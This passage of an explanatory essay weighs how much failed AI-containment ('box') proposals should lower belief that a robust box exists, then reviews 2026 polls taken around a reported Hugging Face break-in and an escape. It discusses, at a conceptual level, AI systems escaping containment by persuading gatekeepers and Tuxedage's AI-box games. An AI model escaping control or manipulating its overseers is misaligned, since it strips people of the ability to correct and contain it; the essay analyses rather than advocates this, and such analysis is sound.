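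A belief of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Each broken proposal multiplies the odds by 0.85 / 0.95, or about 0.895. After one broken proposal, the odds are about 0.895 to 1, so belief falls to about 47%. After ten independent broken proposals, the odds are about 0.33 to 1 (0.895^10), so belief falls to about 25%.

A proposal that survives criticism is much stronger evidence than one that fails. A proposal would survive 15% of the time if a robust box exists, and still 5% of the time if none does, because critics sometimes miss a flaw. One survivor therefore triples the odds that a robust box exists, raising confidence from 50% to 75%. A person starting at 50% who saw ten proposals fail and then one survive would be back at about 50%.

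The percentages are invented, but the reasoning holds for other values. A failure is informative only if it would be noticeably less likely when a robust box exists than when none does. For example, if critics would break an expert team's proposal 40% of the time when a robust box exists and 95% of the time when none does, a single failure lowers belief that one exists from 50% to about 30%, nearly as much as eight casual failures would.

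When a critic finds a fatal flaw in a proposed box, the proposer should usually lose far more confidence in that box than in boxes in general. If they were 70% sure of their design, that figure should drop to nearly zero, but their confidence that someone could design a good box might fall by only three points. It is easy to confuse these two judgments in a heated exchange, and critics may do so as readily as proposers.

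Ten failed proposals lower the belief that a robust box exists to 25% only if the failures are independent, and failures of ten proposals from one person generally aren't. Suppose someone suggests thicker walls, then a longer air gap, then a remote island. All three fail if the system can persuade its gatekeeper. Once the walls have failed for that reason, the island would predictably fail too, whether or not a robust box exists, so its failure doesn't change the odds that one does.

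In the simplest case, proposals that share an idea all stand or fall together. What counts is then the number of separate ideas.

| Ten broken proposals based on | Belief that a robust box exists |
|---|---|
| One idea | 47% |
| Two separate ideas | 44% |
| Five separate ideas | 36% |
| Ten separate ideas | 25% |

Proposals from ten different people may not contain ten separate ideas. Selection can weaken the evidence further. If a critic discusses only proposals that are easy to break, they will all fail whatever the truth is, so an audience that knows how they were chosen should not change its belief at all.

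On these figures, twenty years of rebutting naive proposals should support pessimism only to the extent that the proposals contained new ideas and their proposers had a real chance of finding a robust box, though the experience may feel like stronger evidence. The same calculation applies to a sceptic who has rebutted many careless escape stories.

### Polls before and after July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in gave the public a concrete event to consider as well as arguments. To measure its effect on public opinion, a pollster would need to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after OpenAI's disclosure on July 21. Several pollsters had asked useful questions beforehand.

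| When people answered | Result |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 63% thought AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control |
| May 29–June 3, 2026 | 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life |

The October figure comes from a Yahoo News and YouGov survey described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The voters' answers come from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which also reports that only 6% of them named AI as one of their two most important issues. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about concern and excitement, and the 52% almost exactly matched its 2023 result. The large rise came earlier, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer.

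The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to questions about AI asked in February and March, and again in a survey that closed on July 19, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Repeating those questions would show how opinion changed after the disclosure.

Polls from September onwards can't isolate the effect of the break-in, because there was other alarming news. SmarterArticles reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Soon afterwards, a senior safety researcher at one of the leading companies put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll taken after such warnings.

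An August survey avoids that problem but has an old baseline. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 30% of Americans were angry about AI, up from 19% in late 2024. Many things could have angered people in between, including AI's effect on jobs.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This suggests that there was no large general turn against AI, but someone could become much more worried about an AI escaping and still expect AI to be useful day to day.

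The same poll found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When they had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about models acting on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible, because a person can worry about both dangers and think one is worse.

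Longer-term trends suggest that politics affects the answers. YouGov found in 2023 that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov (2025) found that this concern had grown during 2025, well before the break-in. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest poll, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same events, so if events alone had changed people's minds, both should have moved, unless conservatives heard much less about them or trusted the reports less.

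### Containment and the wider risk

Few of these studies asked what people thought about containment. People can change their estimate of how likely a catastrophe is without changing their view of containment, and vice versa.

Suppose a worried participant's 25% came from multiplying three estimates: a 90% chance that people build a very powerful AI, a 50% chance that it escapes their control, and a 56% chance that the escape becomes a catastrophe. If governments start taking the danger seriously, this person might lower the third estimate to 44%. The overall estimate falls to about 20%, the same change as in the adversarial collaboration, even though the person still sees a 50% chance of escape.

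| Evidence | What people gave their views on | Does it measure belief about containment? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | No, though one crux concerned replication and shutdown |
| Harvard event | Extinction or disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded | No |
| Field's survey | Nine statements about AI | Partly, through the statement about turning AI off |
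| Tuxedage's gatekeepers | Whether an AI or a person playing one would win | Yes, but only for escape by persuasion |
| Robins's debate | Catastrophe caused by AI | No |
| October 2025 poll | Whether AI will become too advanced to control | Partly, since people can lose control in other ways |
| Most other polls | Extinction, harm, or general concern | No |

Some poll questions measure what people want rather than what they expect. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about eight in ten Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. That answer could come from someone who is sure that people can keep control or from someone who is afraid that they can't.
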